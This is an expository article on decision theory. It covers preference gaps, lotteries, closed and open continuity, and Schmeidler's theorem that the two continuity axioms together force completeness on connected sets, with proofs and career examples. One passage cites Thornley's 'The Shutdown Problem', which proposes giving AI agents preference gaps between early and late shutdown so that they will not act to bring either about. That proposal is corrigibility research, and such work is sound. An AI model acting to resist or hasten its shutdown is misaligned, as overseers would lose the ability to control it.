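# When continuity and independence axioms force preferences to be complete

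## Preference gaps, lotteries and two kinds of continuity

An agent has a preference gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Two continuity axioms together rule out such gaps under fairly mild conditions. Both axioms look purely technical, and economists tend to accept them without much discussion.

Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved the general version in a note of barely more than a page. The result is surprising because the assumptions involved have had such different reputations. Completeness, the assumption that there are no gaps, has had critics from the start. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, found it "very dubious" that this idealization was appropriate or even convenient. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 worked out the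 first systematic version of the theory without completeness, thought the axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". (*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes both.)

Continuity has drawn less criticism. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *Connected Incomplete Preferences*, describe Schmeidler's continuity conditions as "seemingly innocuous". Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, quote the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who says such assumptions are by themselves merely technical and have no empirical implications. No finite number of observed choices could refute them. Yet such an assumption determines whether an agent can have preference gaps, which looks like a question about the agent's behavior.

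### Telling a gap from indifference

The basic notion is weak preference, written x ≿ y, meaning that the agent regards x as at least as good as y. Any two options x and y fit one of four patterns, depending on which of x ≿ y and y ≿ x hold.

| x ≿ y | y ≿ x | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) |
| no | yes | strictly prefers y to x (y ≻ x) |
| yes | yes | is indifferent (x ∼ y) |
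| no | no | has a preference gap |

Completeness forbids the bottom row. Much of the literature calls two options in that row incomparable, which means the same thing.

A preorder is a weak preference relation that is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z). It can be complete or have gaps. Khan and Uyanık describe transitivity as consistency and completeness as decisiveness, so the problem, put informally, is whether an agent can be consistent without being decisive. The theorems also need the preference to be nontrivial, meaning that the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another.

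A preference gap and indifference can look alike, since in both cases the agent has no preference and might pick either option. Slightly improving one option can tell them apart. The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it to introduce what Ruth Chang named the Small Improvement Argument. Somebody can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better to her. If she were indifferent, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a higher salary, would make her prefer it, but often she still prefers neither.

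If an agent with transitive preferences is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them, however small, makes the agent prefer it to the other. Call the legal career A, the better-paid version A+ and the musical career B, and suppose that A ∼ B and A+ ≻ A. Then A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, so A+ ≿ B by transitivity. If B ≿ A+ also held, A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ B. If the agent instead has no preference between A and B, and still has none between A+ and B, the lack of preference between A and B must be a gap.

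The argument was applied to preferences before it was applied to values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. More recently, Elliott Thornley used the same test to define preference gaps in *The Shutdown Problem*. On his definitions, an agent prefers X to Y when it would reliably choose X, and a lack of preference is a gap when it would survive at least one improvement or worsening of an option. Thornley wants AI agents to be designed with gaps between early and late shutdown, so that they won't give anything up to bring about either. You are indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, because a fourth bill in either would make you prefer that envelope. But if you had no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as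 a clown, there are probably salaries at which one more dollar for either would still leave you without one, which makes this a gap.

The test can establish a gap but can't rule one out. A gap may well close if the improvement is big enough (a high enough salary will persuade most people to become lawyers), and an agent might face so few options that no small improvement exists. For example, if an agent has exactly two options and a gap between them, there is no third option to test with, and Thornley's definition would class the agent as indifferent. As Thornley notes, his definitions agree with the usual ones once weak preference is transitive and the set of options is rich enough. The theorems use the definitions in the table, which don't require a rich set of options.

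Not everybody accepts that the test finds gaps. Some philosophers think that the person comparing two careers doesn't know which is better. Others, including John Broome, think that such cases are vague, so that it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations holds. Chang thinks that the careers stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls being on a par. Parity makes no difference to the mathematics, because two options on a par still fall in the bottom row of the table. But if one of the other three rows always applies, and it is only indeterminate which one, then there is no gap for a theorem to rule out. These are mostly disputes about value, however, and an agent could have gaps in its preferences even if value had none.

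### Lotteries and Independence

Many options that matter in practice are risky, and risk gives the set of options a useful structure. A lottery assigns a probability to each prize in a finite list, and the probabilities add up to one. A sure prize is a lottery that assigns probability one to that prize.

The mixture ap + (1−a)q of two lotteries p and q gives p with probability a and q with probability 1−a. Suppose p is the legal career for certain and q is a fair coin toss between the legal and the musical career. The half-and-half mixture of p and q then gives the legal career with probability 0.75 and the musical one with probability 0.25. Only these final probabilities matter, however many coin tosses produce them.

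The Independence axiom connects preferences over lotteries to preferences over their mixtures. For all lotteries p, q and r, and every a strictly between 0 and 1:

p ≿ q if and only if ap + (1−a)r ≿ aq + (1−a)r.

Suppose somebody prefers the better-paid legal career to the worse-paid one. She should then also prefer a coin toss between the better-paid legal career and music to a coin toss between the worse-paid one and music. If the coin lands on music, she gets the same thing either way, so only the difference between the legal careers matters.

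Because Independence is an "if and only if" condition, a gap between p and q carries over to every mixture of p with r and the same mixture of q with r. For example, two tickets might both leave you in your present job with probability 0.99, with one giving you the legal career otherwise and the other giving you the musical career. An agent with a gap between the careers also has a gap between the tickets, even though the tickets are nearly identical. So an agent that satisfies Independence and has any gap has gaps between lotteries that are as close together as you like.

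### Closed and open continuity

The continuity axioms use two notions from topology, closed sets and open sets. For the sets in these examples, it is enough to say that a set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A set is open if each member has some space around it that lies entirely inside the set. The real numbers from 0 to 1 form a closed set if both endpoints are included and an open set if both are excluded. If only one endpoint is included, the set is neither closed nor open.

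A set is connected if it cannot be split into two nonempty, disjoint open parts. Consider the set of all legal and musical careers, where only salary varies within each profession. This set is not connected, because it splits into legal careers and musical ones, and no gradual change in salary leads from one to the other. But a lottery can mix a legal career with a musical one, and gradually shifting the weights leads from the first to the second. Any lottery can be turned into any other in the same way, so the set of all lotteries over a finite list of prizes is always connected.

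For any option x, the weak upper set of x contains the options y with y ≿ x, and its weak lower set contains those with x ≿ y. The strict upper set contains the options strictly better than x, and the strict lower set contains those strictly worse.

- **Closed continuity**: for every x, the weak upper set and the weak lower set are closed.
- **Open continuity**: for every x, the strict upper set and the strict lower set are open.

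Let x be a musical career. If a legal career is at least as good as x at every salary above $100,000, then closed continuity implies that it is also at least as good at exactly $100,000. If the legal career at $100,000 is strictly better than x, then open continuity implies that it remains strictly better after some small enough pay cut, perhaps of one cent. Both conditions seem hard to object to.

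The meaning of "continuous" varies between papers. Khan and Uyanık call a relation continuous if it satisfies both conditions. Gorno and Rivello require only closed continuity, so their continuous preferences can have many gaps.

For lotteries there are versions of both axioms in which only the probabilities move. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, uses these:

- **Closed continuity for lotteries** (the Herstein-Milnor axiom, or mixture continuity): for all p, q and r, the set of weights a between 0 and 1 for which ap + (1−a)q ≿ r is closed.
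- **Open continuity for lotteries** (the strong Archimedean axiom): if p ≻ q, then for every r there is some a strictly between 0 and 1 with ap + (1−a)r ≻ q.

McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, give a more intuitive version of the Herstein-Milnor axiom that is equivalent under Independence. If q with an added chance of p is strictly better than r, however small that chance, then q alone must be at least as good as r.

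The strong Archimedean axiom addresses the opposite worry, that an arbitrarily small chance of some other outcome might destroy a preference. Let p be ten dollars, q five dollars and r death. The axiom then requires some positive probability of death, perhaps a tiny one, at which you would still prefer the gamble on ten dollars to a certain five. Under Independence, you would also prefer the gamble at every smaller probability of death. A gamble with a smaller chance of r is a mixture of p and the original gamble, and since both are strictly better than q, so is the mixture.

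The weak Archimedean axiom makes the same demand only when r is worse than q. If r is at least as good as q, Independence already ensures that p mixed with a chance of r is still preferred to q. The strong axiom therefore goes beyond the weak one only when there is a preference gap between r and q, so an agent without gaps satisfies both or neither.

In the lottery axioms, only the weight a varies, so they could in principle be much weaker than the axioms for sets of options. Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, point out that this difference disappears under Independence when preferences are transitive. Dubra proves this for finitely many prizes, which allows him to extend Schmeidler's result to lotteries.

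### Why nobody noticed the difference

If an agent has no gaps, closed continuity and open continuity are the same condition. The proof takes two lines. Fix x and look at all options y that are *not* in its weak upper set, so that y ≿ x fails. By completeness x ≿ y must then hold, and together these mean x ≻ y. So:

all options outside the weak upper set of x = the strict lower set of x.

A set is closed exactly when its complement is open. If preferences are complete, the complement of the weak upper set is the strict lower set, so the first is closed exactly when the second is open. The same holds for the weak lower set and the strict upper set. Under completeness, each of the two axioms therefore implies the other. Dubra calls the corresponding fact for lotteries trivial and credits Aumann with stating it first.

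Continuity is probably seen as innocent in good part because most of the theory assumed completeness, and under that assumption it made no difference which version of continuity an author used. McCarthy and Mikkola see the strong Archimedean axiom and the Herstein-Milnor axiom as different ways of ruling out infinitesimal differences in value, which few people object to when preferences are complete. They find it remarkable that ruling out all such differences should force an agent to accept completeness, a more controversial axiom.

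With a gap, the first step of the proof fails. If y ≿ x doesn't hold, y might be strictly worse than x, but it might also have a gap with x. The equation becomes:

all options outside the weak upper set of x = the strict lower set of x, together with all options that have a gap with x.

Closed continuity still makes the union of the two groups on the right-hand side open, but the strict lower set need not be open by itself. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) note in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* that, without completeness, neither continuity condition implies the other. Assuming both is therefore stronger than assuming either alone.

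The trouble comes from options on the border between the two groups. Let y be an option with both strictly worse options than x and options that have a gap with x arbitrarily close to it. Closed continuity implies x ≿ y, because y is a limit of options that are worse than x. Open continuity implies that y is not strictly worse than x, because otherwise all options sufficiently close to y would also be strictly worse, and some of them aren't. So x ∼ y. An agent that satisfies both axioms must therefore be indifferent between x and every option on that border, which is strange to require of an agent that can't compare x with some options arbitrarily close to the border.

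Suppose an agent never compares two different options, so there is a preference gap between every such pair. Both axioms still hold. The weak upper and lower sets of any option x contain only x, and a single point is closed in any ordinary space of options. The strict sets are empty, and the empty set is open. This is why the theorems need nontriviality.

### A preference with gaps over three prizes

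The most common way to model an agent with gaps over lotteries is to give it several utility functions and let it rank two lotteries only when all of them agree. Call this a unanimity preference. Economists know it as the expected multi-utility model, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok introduced in 2004. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, state it for a finite set of prizes. With 𝒰 as the set of utility functions and p(z) as the probability that p gives to prize z:

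p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)u(z) for every u in 𝒰.

The agent has a gap between p and q when one utility function in the set 𝒰 gives p strictly higher expected utility and another gives q strictly higher expected utility. If 𝒰 contains only one function, there are no gaps and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. One natural reading is that the agent isn't sure of its own tastes. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes such an interpretation, in which 𝒰 contains every utility function the agent finds plausible as an account of its preferences, and the unanimity preference is the part of the ranking it feels confident about.

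Let the prizes be Raz's careers again, with two utility functions. The function u₁ favours music, and u₂ favours the law.

| Prize | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A (legal career) | 0 | 2 |
| A+ (legal career, better paid) | 1 | 3 |
| B (musical career) | 3 | 0 |

Numbers in different columns are not comparable, and doubling every number in one column would change no preference. A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so A+ ≻ A. B scores higher than A on u₁ (3 against 0) but lower on u₂ (0 against 2), so there is a preference gap between A and B. There is also a gap between A+ and B, because B scores higher on u₁ (3 against 1) but lower on u₂ (0 against 3). As in the small-improvement test, improving A to A+ does not help the agent decide between it and B.

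Lotteries work the same way. A fair coin toss between A+ and B has expected utilities (2, 1.5). Compared with the sure legal career A, at (0, 2), it is better on u₁ and worse on u₂, so the preference gap remains. If the chance of A+ rises to 80%, the expected utilities become (1.4, 2.4). Both are higher than A's, so the agent strictly prefers the gamble.

This preference is reflexive, transitive and nontrivial. It also satisfies Independence, because mixing p and q with the same r multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by the positive number a under both functions, and so preserves their order.

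If we plot the expected value of u₁ on the horizontal axis and that of u₂ on the vertical axis, the lotteries fill a triangle with corners at (0, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 0), and different lotteries land on different points. The agent is indifferent between two lotteries only if they have the same coordinates, so when it has no preference between two different lotteries, it has a preference gap.

For any lottery inside the triangle, the lotteries that are at least as good lie above it, to its right, or both, so the preferred directions form a right-angled wedge with its tip at that lottery. The worse lotteries lie in the opposite wedge, below and to the left. The gaps are in the two remaining quarters, up and to the left or down and to the right. Under Independence, only the direction from one lottery to the other matters, so the wedge has the same shape and orientation wherever its tip is. McCarthy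 and Mikkola show that a set of favourable directions captures the whole preference for every preorder that satisfies Independence, with or without utility functions. If the agent had only u₁, the wedge would widen into the half-plane to the right, leaving no gaps.

Each edge of the wedge corresponds to a trade in probability. Moving three percentage points from A, two to A+ and one to B, raises the expected value of u₁ by 0.05 without changing that of u₂, which is a move straight to the right. Moving two points from A and one from B to A+ raises u₂ by 0.05 without changing u₁, which is a move straight up. The agent strictly prefers the result of either trade to the original lottery. But if the first trade moves even slightly more to B, and correspondingly less to A+, u₂ falls and there is a gap, so this preference satisfies closed continuity and violates open continuity.

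## Schmeidler's theorem and its proof

Because the preference over the three careers has gaps, it could not have satisfied both kinds of continuity. The lotteries over three prizes form a connected set, and for connected sets Schmeidler proved this:

**Theorem (1971).** Let ≿ be a nontrivial preorder on a connected set of options. If ≿ satisfies both closed continuity and open continuity, then ≿ is complete.

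Schmeidler's theorem does not involve lotteries, Independence or utility functions. The options could be salaries, bundles of goods or places to live, provided we can say which sets of them are open.

The proof uses the fact that if the set of all options is connected, any nonempty subset that is both open and closed contains every option. The complement of such a subset is also open, so the two are disjoint open sets that together contain every option, and connectedness requires one of them to be empty. The proof describes the same subset in two ways, once with strict preference, which shows that it is open, and once with weak preference, which shows that it is closed.

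### The proof

**Step 1. If x ≻ y, then every option is strictly better than y or strictly worse than x (or both).**

Let S be the set of options z with z ≻ y or x ≻ z, and let W be the set of options z with z ≿ y or x ≿ z. S is contained in W, and transitivity gives the reverse. Suppose z ≿ y. If z ≻ y, then z is in S. Otherwise z ∼ y, and since x ≻ y, we get x ≻ z, so z is again in S. (The same argument shows that any improvement breaks indifference.) Now suppose x ≿ z. If x ≻ z, then z is in S. Otherwise z ∼ x, and since x ≻ y, we get z ≻ y, so z is in S. Therefore S and W are the same set.

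Open continuity makes S a union of two open sets, so S is open. Closed continuity makes W a union of two closed sets, so W is closed. Since S = W, this set is both open and closed. It is also nonempty, because x ≻ y implies that it contains x. The options form a connected set, so it contains all of them.

**Step 2. There are no gaps.**

Suppose v and w are incomparable. Because the preference is nontrivial, there are options x and y with x ≻ y. By Step 1, v ≻ y or x ≻ v.

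If v ≻ y, Step 1 applies to this pair too, so w ≻ y or v ≻ w. The gap excludes v ≻ w, so w ≻ y, and both v and w are strictly better than y.

Let T be the set of options strictly worse than both v and w. T is also the set of options weakly worse than both. To see this, suppose v ≿ z and w ≿ z. If z ≿ v, then w ≿ v by transitivity, which is impossible because v and w are incomparable. So v ≻ z, and w ≻ z for the same reason. T is open by open continuity, closed by closed continuity, and nonempty because it contains y. By connectedness, T contains every option, including v, which is a contradiction because v is not strictly worse than itself.

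The case x ≻ v uses the same argument with the order reversed. Step 1 for the pair x ≻ v gives x ≻ w, since v and w are incomparable and so w ≻ v is impossible. The set of options strictly better than both v and w equals the set of options weakly better than both, so it is both open and closed. It contains x, so by connectedness it contains every option, including v. Then v is strictly better than itself, a contradiction that completes the proof.

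Giarlotta and Watson (2020) observe in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* that Schmeidler's proof mixes an argument about order with one about topology, which makes it hard to see what each assumption contributes. They separate the two arguments. The strict and weak descriptions define the same set by transitivity alone, for any preorder, complete or not. Continuity and connectedness are needed only afterwards, to show that this set is the whole space. Nontriviality is used only at the start of Step 2, to supply the pair x ≻ y. If an agent has no strict preferences, Step 1 holds trivially and the proof establishes nothing further.

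### How much Step 1 already excludes

Giarlotta and Watson call a preference strictly covering if it satisfies the conclusion of Step 1, because the options above y and those below x then cover the whole set. This property alone rules out the gaps that philosophers care about most. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between A and B. By the covering property, B is better than A or worse than A+. It isn't better than A, so it is worse than A+. The agent therefore prefers any improved version of A to B, however small the improvement, just as if the agent had been indifferent between A and B.

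Step 1 therefore implies that no gap can pass the small-improvement test. Thornley's definitions use that test, so under them the proof could end with Step 1.

Step 2 deals with gaps that any improvement to either option would close. For example, suppose jobs differ in salary and in the share of the week spent outdoors. The agent always prefers the higher salary and has a gap between any two different jobs with the same salary, so one more cent for either job closes the gap. This preference is transitive and nontrivial, and it satisfies open continuity and the covering property, but it violates closed continuity. If the salaries in a series of outdoor jobs fall towards $50,000, every job in the series is better than an indoor job at $50,000, but the limit of the series, the outdoor job at exactly $50,000, has a gap with that indoor job.

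The preference over the three careers already fails at Step 1. B has a gap with both A and A+, so the set S of lotteries that are better than A or worse than A+ leaves out B. S is closed, so it must fail to be open. A lottery with a one-third chance of the musical career B and a two-thirds chance of the legal career A has expected utilities (1, 4/3). The better-paid legal career A+, at (1, 3), ties with it on u₁ and beats it on u₂, so the lottery is worse than A+ and belongs to S. Raising the chance of music by any amount pushes u₁ above 1. The new lottery has a gap with both A+ and A, so it lies outside S.

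### Eilenberg and Sonnenschein

Thirty years before Schmeidler derived completeness from transitivity, the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg derived transitivity from completeness. According to Khan and Uyanık (2019), in *On an Extension of a Theorem of Eilenberg*, his 1941 theorem states that a preference on a connected set is transitive if it is complete, satisfies both kinds of continuity and allows no indifference between two different options.

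Eilenberg's method differs from Schmeidler's. Suppose a ≻ b and b ≻ c. He first shows that the weak upper set of b is connected. If it split into two closed pieces, we could add everything weakly worse than b to the piece containing b, and the result would still be closed and disjoint from the other piece. These two closed sets would then split the whole set of options, which is impossible because that set is connected. He then compares the members of the weak upper set with c. None of them is c, so by completeness and the absence of indifference each is strictly better or strictly worse than c. The better ones and the worse ones form two disjoint open parts of a connected set, so one part must be empty. Since b is better than c, every member is better than c, including a.

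Khan and Uyanık reach the same result through the covering property. Step 1 required transitivity only for options indifferent to x or y. If the agent is never indifferent between different options, the only such options are x and y themselves, which are in S anyway. So the covering property holds even without transitivity. Applied to a ≻ b, it implies that c is better than b or worse than a. Since c isn't better than b, a ≻ c.

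This argument never uses completeness, and Step 2 works in much the same way without indifference. Khan and Uyanık (2018) therefore drop completeness from Eilenberg's assumptions and derive it instead. They show that if an agent has at least one strict preference, is never indifferent, and satisfies both kinds of continuity on a connected set, then its preferences must be transitive and complete.

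But few agents in economics are like that. Eilenberg also showed that a connected set with more than one point allows such an ordering exactly when the set of ordered pairs of different points is disconnected. This is true of a line, because two points on a line can't trade places without meeting, so the pairs with the first point on the left are disconnected from those with the first point on the right. But in the triangle of lotteries over three prizes, two points can trade places by moving around each other. If the agent prefers the first point at the start, it must prefer the second after the swap, and by continuity the preference can't reverse without passing through indifference. So with three or more prizes, an agent with complete preferences that are continuous in both senses must be indifferent between some different lotteries.

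Sonnenschein (1965), in *The Relationship Between Transitive Preference and the Structure of the Choice Space*, allowed indifference and looked for conditions under which transitive indifference is enough to make the whole preference transitive. As Khan and Uyanık report his results, one of them replaces Eilenberg's assumption of no indifference with semi-transitivity, which means that if x ≻ y, then x is strictly better than anything indifferent to y, and anything indifferent to x is strictly better than y. Step 1 uses no other transitivity, so the covering property follows again.

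Completeness and the covering property together imply full transitivity. Suppose a ≿ b and b ≿ c but not a ≿ c. Then c ≻ a by completeness, so b ≻ a or c ≻ b by the covering property. The first contradicts a ≿ b, and the second contradicts b ≿ c.

In 1967 Lorimer claimed that Sonnenschein's theorems were theorems of set theory rather than topology. Khan and Uyanık reply that Lorimer assumes the step that Eilenberg and Sonnenschein had needed continuity and connectedness to prove. Sonnenschein himself replied that Lorimer's conditions would be unnatural and of little use in economics.

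Schmeidler's note cited none of this earlier work. It showed that a standard assumption in economic theory was redundant. Khan and Uyanık point to Gérard Debreu's 1954 theorem on representing preferences by a continuous utility function, and to the classical proofs that competitive markets have an equilibrium. These results assume completeness, transitivity and continuity on connected sets, and dropping completeness would not change which preferences they cover.

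Because of the same redundancy, dropping the completeness assumption from a theorem may not make it more general. In 1969 Schmeidler proved that an equilibrium exists in markets with a continuum of traders whose preferences may be incomplete. If he had assumed both kinds of continuity there, as he did in 1971, the traders' preferences would have had to be complete, and an earlier theorem of Aumann's would already have covered them.

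### A topology built from the preference

A different topology, and so a different notion of closeness between options, could make both continuity conditions hold for a preference with gaps, but the set of options may then not be connected. If every set of options is open, then every set is also closed, and any preference satisfies both conditions. The set of options is no longer connected, however, because any way of dividing it in two is a division into open parts. Declaring fewer sets open makes connectedness easier to satisfy and continuity harder.

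Giarlotta and Watson's restatement of the theorem implies that no choice of topology offers a compromise. For the preference to satisfy both conditions, all the strict upper and lower sets must be open, and so must the complements of all the weak upper and lower sets. These sets, together with everything that can be made from them by finite intersections and arbitrary unions, form what Giarlotta and Watson call the order-section topology. The preference satisfies both conditions in this topology, and any other topology in which it does so contains all the same open sets and more. If one of those richer topologies is connected, the order-section topology must be connected too, since any split of the options into two disjoint nonempty open sets in the order-section topology would also be one in the richer topology.

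The theorem then no longer needs a separately given topology: *a nontrivial preorder is complete if its order-section topology is connected.* Equivalently, if a nontrivial preorder is incomplete, its order-section topology is disconnected, and so is any other topology in which both continuity conditions hold.

The proof also shows where the space of lotteries splits. In the three-career example, let S again be the set from Step 1, the lotteries better than A or worse than A+. S is both open and closed in the order-section topology, and B lies outside it. The lottery with exactly a one-third chance of music, and otherwise the worse-paid legal career, is on one side of the split. Lotteries with a slightly higher chance of music are on the other side, even though they can be arbitrarily close to the first lottery by any ordinary standard. To keep both conditions, the agent's designer would have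 to treat that small difference in probability as a jump between separate regions.

The converse of the restated theorem is false, because a complete ranking of three options, each strictly better than the next, also has a disconnected order-section topology. Giarlotta and Watson restated the theorem mainly to extend it to agents with two related preference relations.

### Is continuity merely technical?

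Wakker (1988) remarks in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that topological assumptions are merely technical and have no empirical implications. Khan and Uyanık quote this remark as an example of the opinion that Schmeidler's theorem undermines, but they concede that they have cut it short. Wakker's next paragraph warns that one should judge conditions in combination rather than one by one. He finds it "very bothersome" that the exact empirical meaning of continuity is usually unclear.

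No finite set of choices can refute continuity by itself. Take finitely many lotteries and any pattern of strict preferences, indifferences and gaps between them. Surround each lottery with an open region small enough that no two regions overlap. Let any two lotteries from different regions stand in the same relation as the original lotteries in those regions, and let the agent be indifferent between all other pairs. Every strict upper or lower set is then empty or a union of regions, so it is open. The complement of every weak upper or lower set is also empty or a union of regions, so the weak sets are closed. The agent's preferences therefore satisfy both kinds of continuity and match all the observations. They will often violate transitivity, but continuity alone doesn't require transitivity.

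Once other axioms are in place, the situation changes. In Wakker's example, a scientist observes how somebody ranks 27 options, each of which has a score of −1, 0 or 1 on three attributes. Write (1, 0, 0) for an option that scores 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the others. The observations include these:

- (−1, 0, 0) ∼ (0, −1, 0)
- (1, −1, 0) ∼ (−1, 1, 0)
- (1, 0, 0) ≻ (0, 1, 0)

The scientist wonders whether the person adds up values W₁, W₂ and W₃ for the three attributes. If so, the two indifferences mean that W₁(−1) + W₂(0) = W₁(0) + W₂(−1) and W₁(1) + W₂(−1) = W₁(−1) + W₂(1). Adding these equations and cancelling gives W₁(1) + W₂(0) = W₁(0) + W₂(1). The person would then be indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which contradicts the third observation.

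Yet none of the 27 observations violates completeness, transitivity, continuity, or the requirement that a score shared by two options not affect which one is preferred. A theorem in the same paper shows that a preference over three attributes, each of which matters to the agent and can take any real number as its score, satisfies all four conditions only if it has a continuous additive representation. So the data rule out the four conditions holding together. A scientist who is confident of the other three can conclude that the person's preferences are not continuous.

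Khan and Uyanık give a shorter example. Suppose someone choosing among nonnegative numbers picks 1 over 0, then 2 over 1, then 0 over 2. These choices form a cycle, so the person's preference isn't transitive. But Eilenberg's theorem (without completeness) implies that a continuous preference is transitive if the person is never indifferent between different numbers. So if there is no such indifference, these three choices show that the preference isn't continuous.

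Preference gaps allow a test of the same kind. Suppose repeated choices convince an observer that an agent prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. This is the small-improvement pattern, and it violates the covering property. If the agent's preferences are transitive and the set of options is connected, those preferences can't satisfy both kinds of continuity. The observer needs more than one choice per pair to tell a lack of preference from a weak preference, but the test doesn't involve limits or infinitely many options.

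Wakker and Schmeidler seem to disagree little on this point. Schmeidler, whom Khan and Uyanık quote at more length, agreed that topological conditions lack the intuitive meaning of order properties, and that people assume them only to make mathematical tools available. He added that they may imply "a very restrictive condition of plausible nature", as in his theorem. Both thought that continuity has no behavioral content by itself but may acquire some when combined with other assumptions. Kenneth Arrow, whom Wakker also cites, came closer to the view that Khan and Uyanık oppose when he called a related continuity axiom a "harmless simplification".

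Finite observations still can't settle which kind of continuity an agent with gaps violates. Suppose the observed pattern is transitive. One way to extend it to all lotteries is to leave a gap between any two different lotteries unless both were among those observed. Every weak upper or lower set is then finite, hence closed, so closed continuity holds. Another way is to use the small regions again, with indifference inside each region and gaps elsewhere wherever nothing was observed. Every strict upper or lower set is then open, so open continuity holds. Both extensions are transitive and agree with all the observations. An observer who sees the small-improvement pattern can therefore reject the two continuity conditions as a pair but has no evidence against either one in particular.

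## Why the set of options must be connected

Schmeidler's theorem fails if the options come in two separate pieces. Let the options be the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and those strictly between 2 and 3. A number x below 1 stands for a legal career with a salary of x times $100,000, and 2 + x stands for a musical career with the same salary. So 0.5 is law at $50,000 and 2.5 is music at $50,000. The agent prefers more money within either profession, but between any legal career and any musical one, it neither has a preference nor is indifferent.

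This preference is reflexive, transitive and nontrivial, and it satisfies both continuity conditions. For the option 0.5, the weak upper set runs from 0.5, inclusive, up to 1. It is closed because the only limit it lacks is 1, which isn't an option. The weak lower set is closed too, since it lacks only 0, which isn't an option either. The strict sets leave out 0.5 itself, so they are open. The same reasoning works for every other option. The gaps also pass the small-improvement test, since 0.5 and 0.6 both have a gap with 2.5.

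The proof fails at Step 1. The agent prefers 0.6 to 0.4, and the options better than 0.4 or worse than 0.6 are exactly the legal careers. This set is both open and closed, as the proof requires, but when the options form two separate pieces, such a set needn't contain all of them.

Khan and Uyanık prove that a set of options is connected exactly when every nontrivial, transitive preference on it that satisfies both kinds of continuity is complete. Schmeidler's theorem shows that connectedness is sufficient. To see that it is also necessary, suppose the set splits into two nonempty, disjoint open parts, Y and Z, and a preference ranks everything in Z above everything in Y but makes no other comparisons. Every upper or lower set is then Y, Z or empty. All three are both open and closed, so the preference satisfies both kinds of continuity. It is also nontrivial and transitive, but it is incomplete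 because it doesn't compare options within Y or within Z.

In this construction an option isn't at least as good as itself, as a preorder requires. Making the relation reflexive adds each option to its own weak upper and lower sets, which remain closed wherever single points are closed. Some options still can't be compared if Y or Z has at least two members. The only exception in such a space is a set of two isolated options, because a strict preference between them ranks the only pair.

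### How one comparison spreads

A component is a connected subset that no larger connected subset contains. The careers above have two components, one for each profession. Khan and Uyanık show that a preorder satisfying both kinds of continuity is complete if it meets two requirements:

- every component contains a strict preference;
- for every pair of components, some option in one is comparable to some option in the other.

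The number of components doesn't matter. The agent that ranks by salary meets only the requirement about strict preferences. An agent that prefers every musical career to every legal one, but compares no two careers in the same profession, meets only the requirement about pairs. Both agents leave some pairs of careers uncompared.

Suppose the agent that ranks by salary also prefers music to law at $50,000, so that 2.5 ≻ 0.5. By transitivity, it prefers any musical career that pays at least $50,000 to any legal career that pays at most $50,000. If it has gaps in all other comparisons between the professions, it violates open continuity, because the legal careers worse than 2.5 would include 0.5 but no career that pays even one cent more.

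So 2.5 must also be better than some legal careers that pay more than $50,000. If it is not better than all legal careers, let c be the salary at which they stop being worse than 2.5. The legal career that pays c is on the border of the careers worse than 2.5, so the two continuity conditions again force the agent to be indifferent between it and 2.5. The agent therefore prefers any legal career that pays more than c to 2.5. Either way, 2.5 has no gap with any legal career.

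The same argument applies if we hold a legal career fixed and vary the musician's salary. The legal career is comparable to 2.5, so it is also comparable to every other musical career, and no gaps remain. The agent can still rank the professions in different ways. It could prefer every musical career to every legal one, or it could treat being a musician as worth an extra $10,000 a year, so that 2.5 ∼ 0.6.

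The general proof uses the fact that a set that is both open and closed contains either all of a component or none of it. By the reasoning of Step 1, the options that are better than 0.5 or worse than 0.6 form such a set. If 2.5 ≻ 0.5, the set contains one musical career and therefore all of them, so no musical career can have gaps with both 0.5 and 0.6.

Comparisons of this kind are common. Khan and Uyanık point to John Broome's 1972 theorem about markets in which people trade money and goods that come only in whole units. Each number of units gives a separate component of the set of options. Broome assumed that people prefer more money when the number of units stays the same, and that for any two numbers of units, some amounts of money would make a person indifferent between them. These two assumptions meet both requirements, so he didn't need to assume completeness separately.

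Even a set of options made up of separate pieces therefore leaves only limited room for gaps. Somebody torn between law and music would probably still choose a very well-paid legal career over a musical career that pays almost nothing. Suppose her preferences are transitive and satisfy both kinds of continuity, and she always prefers more money within a profession. Then she can compare either all legal careers with all musical ones or none of them, so that single comparison rules out every gap between the professions.

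Comparing both professions with something else doesn't have this effect. Suppose the options also include a third component, unemployment at various levels of benefits, and the agent prefers higher benefits to lower ones and any career to unemployment. The agent can still have a gap between every legal career and every musical one, even though it compares every other pair of components. Both continuity conditions hold, because the upper and lower sets of any option outside a profession each contain either all of that profession or none of it.

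A third component also matters for results like Eilenberg's, which derive transitivity instead of assuming it. If there are only one or two components, a preference must be transitive as well as complete when it meets the requirements above, satisfies both kinds of continuity and has no indifference between different options. Khan and Uyanık give a counterexample with three intervals. The agent ranks numbers by size within each interval. Between intervals, the agent prefers any number in the second to any in the first, any in the third to any in the second, and any in the first to any in the third. This preference is complete and satisfies both continuity conditions, but it is not transitive.

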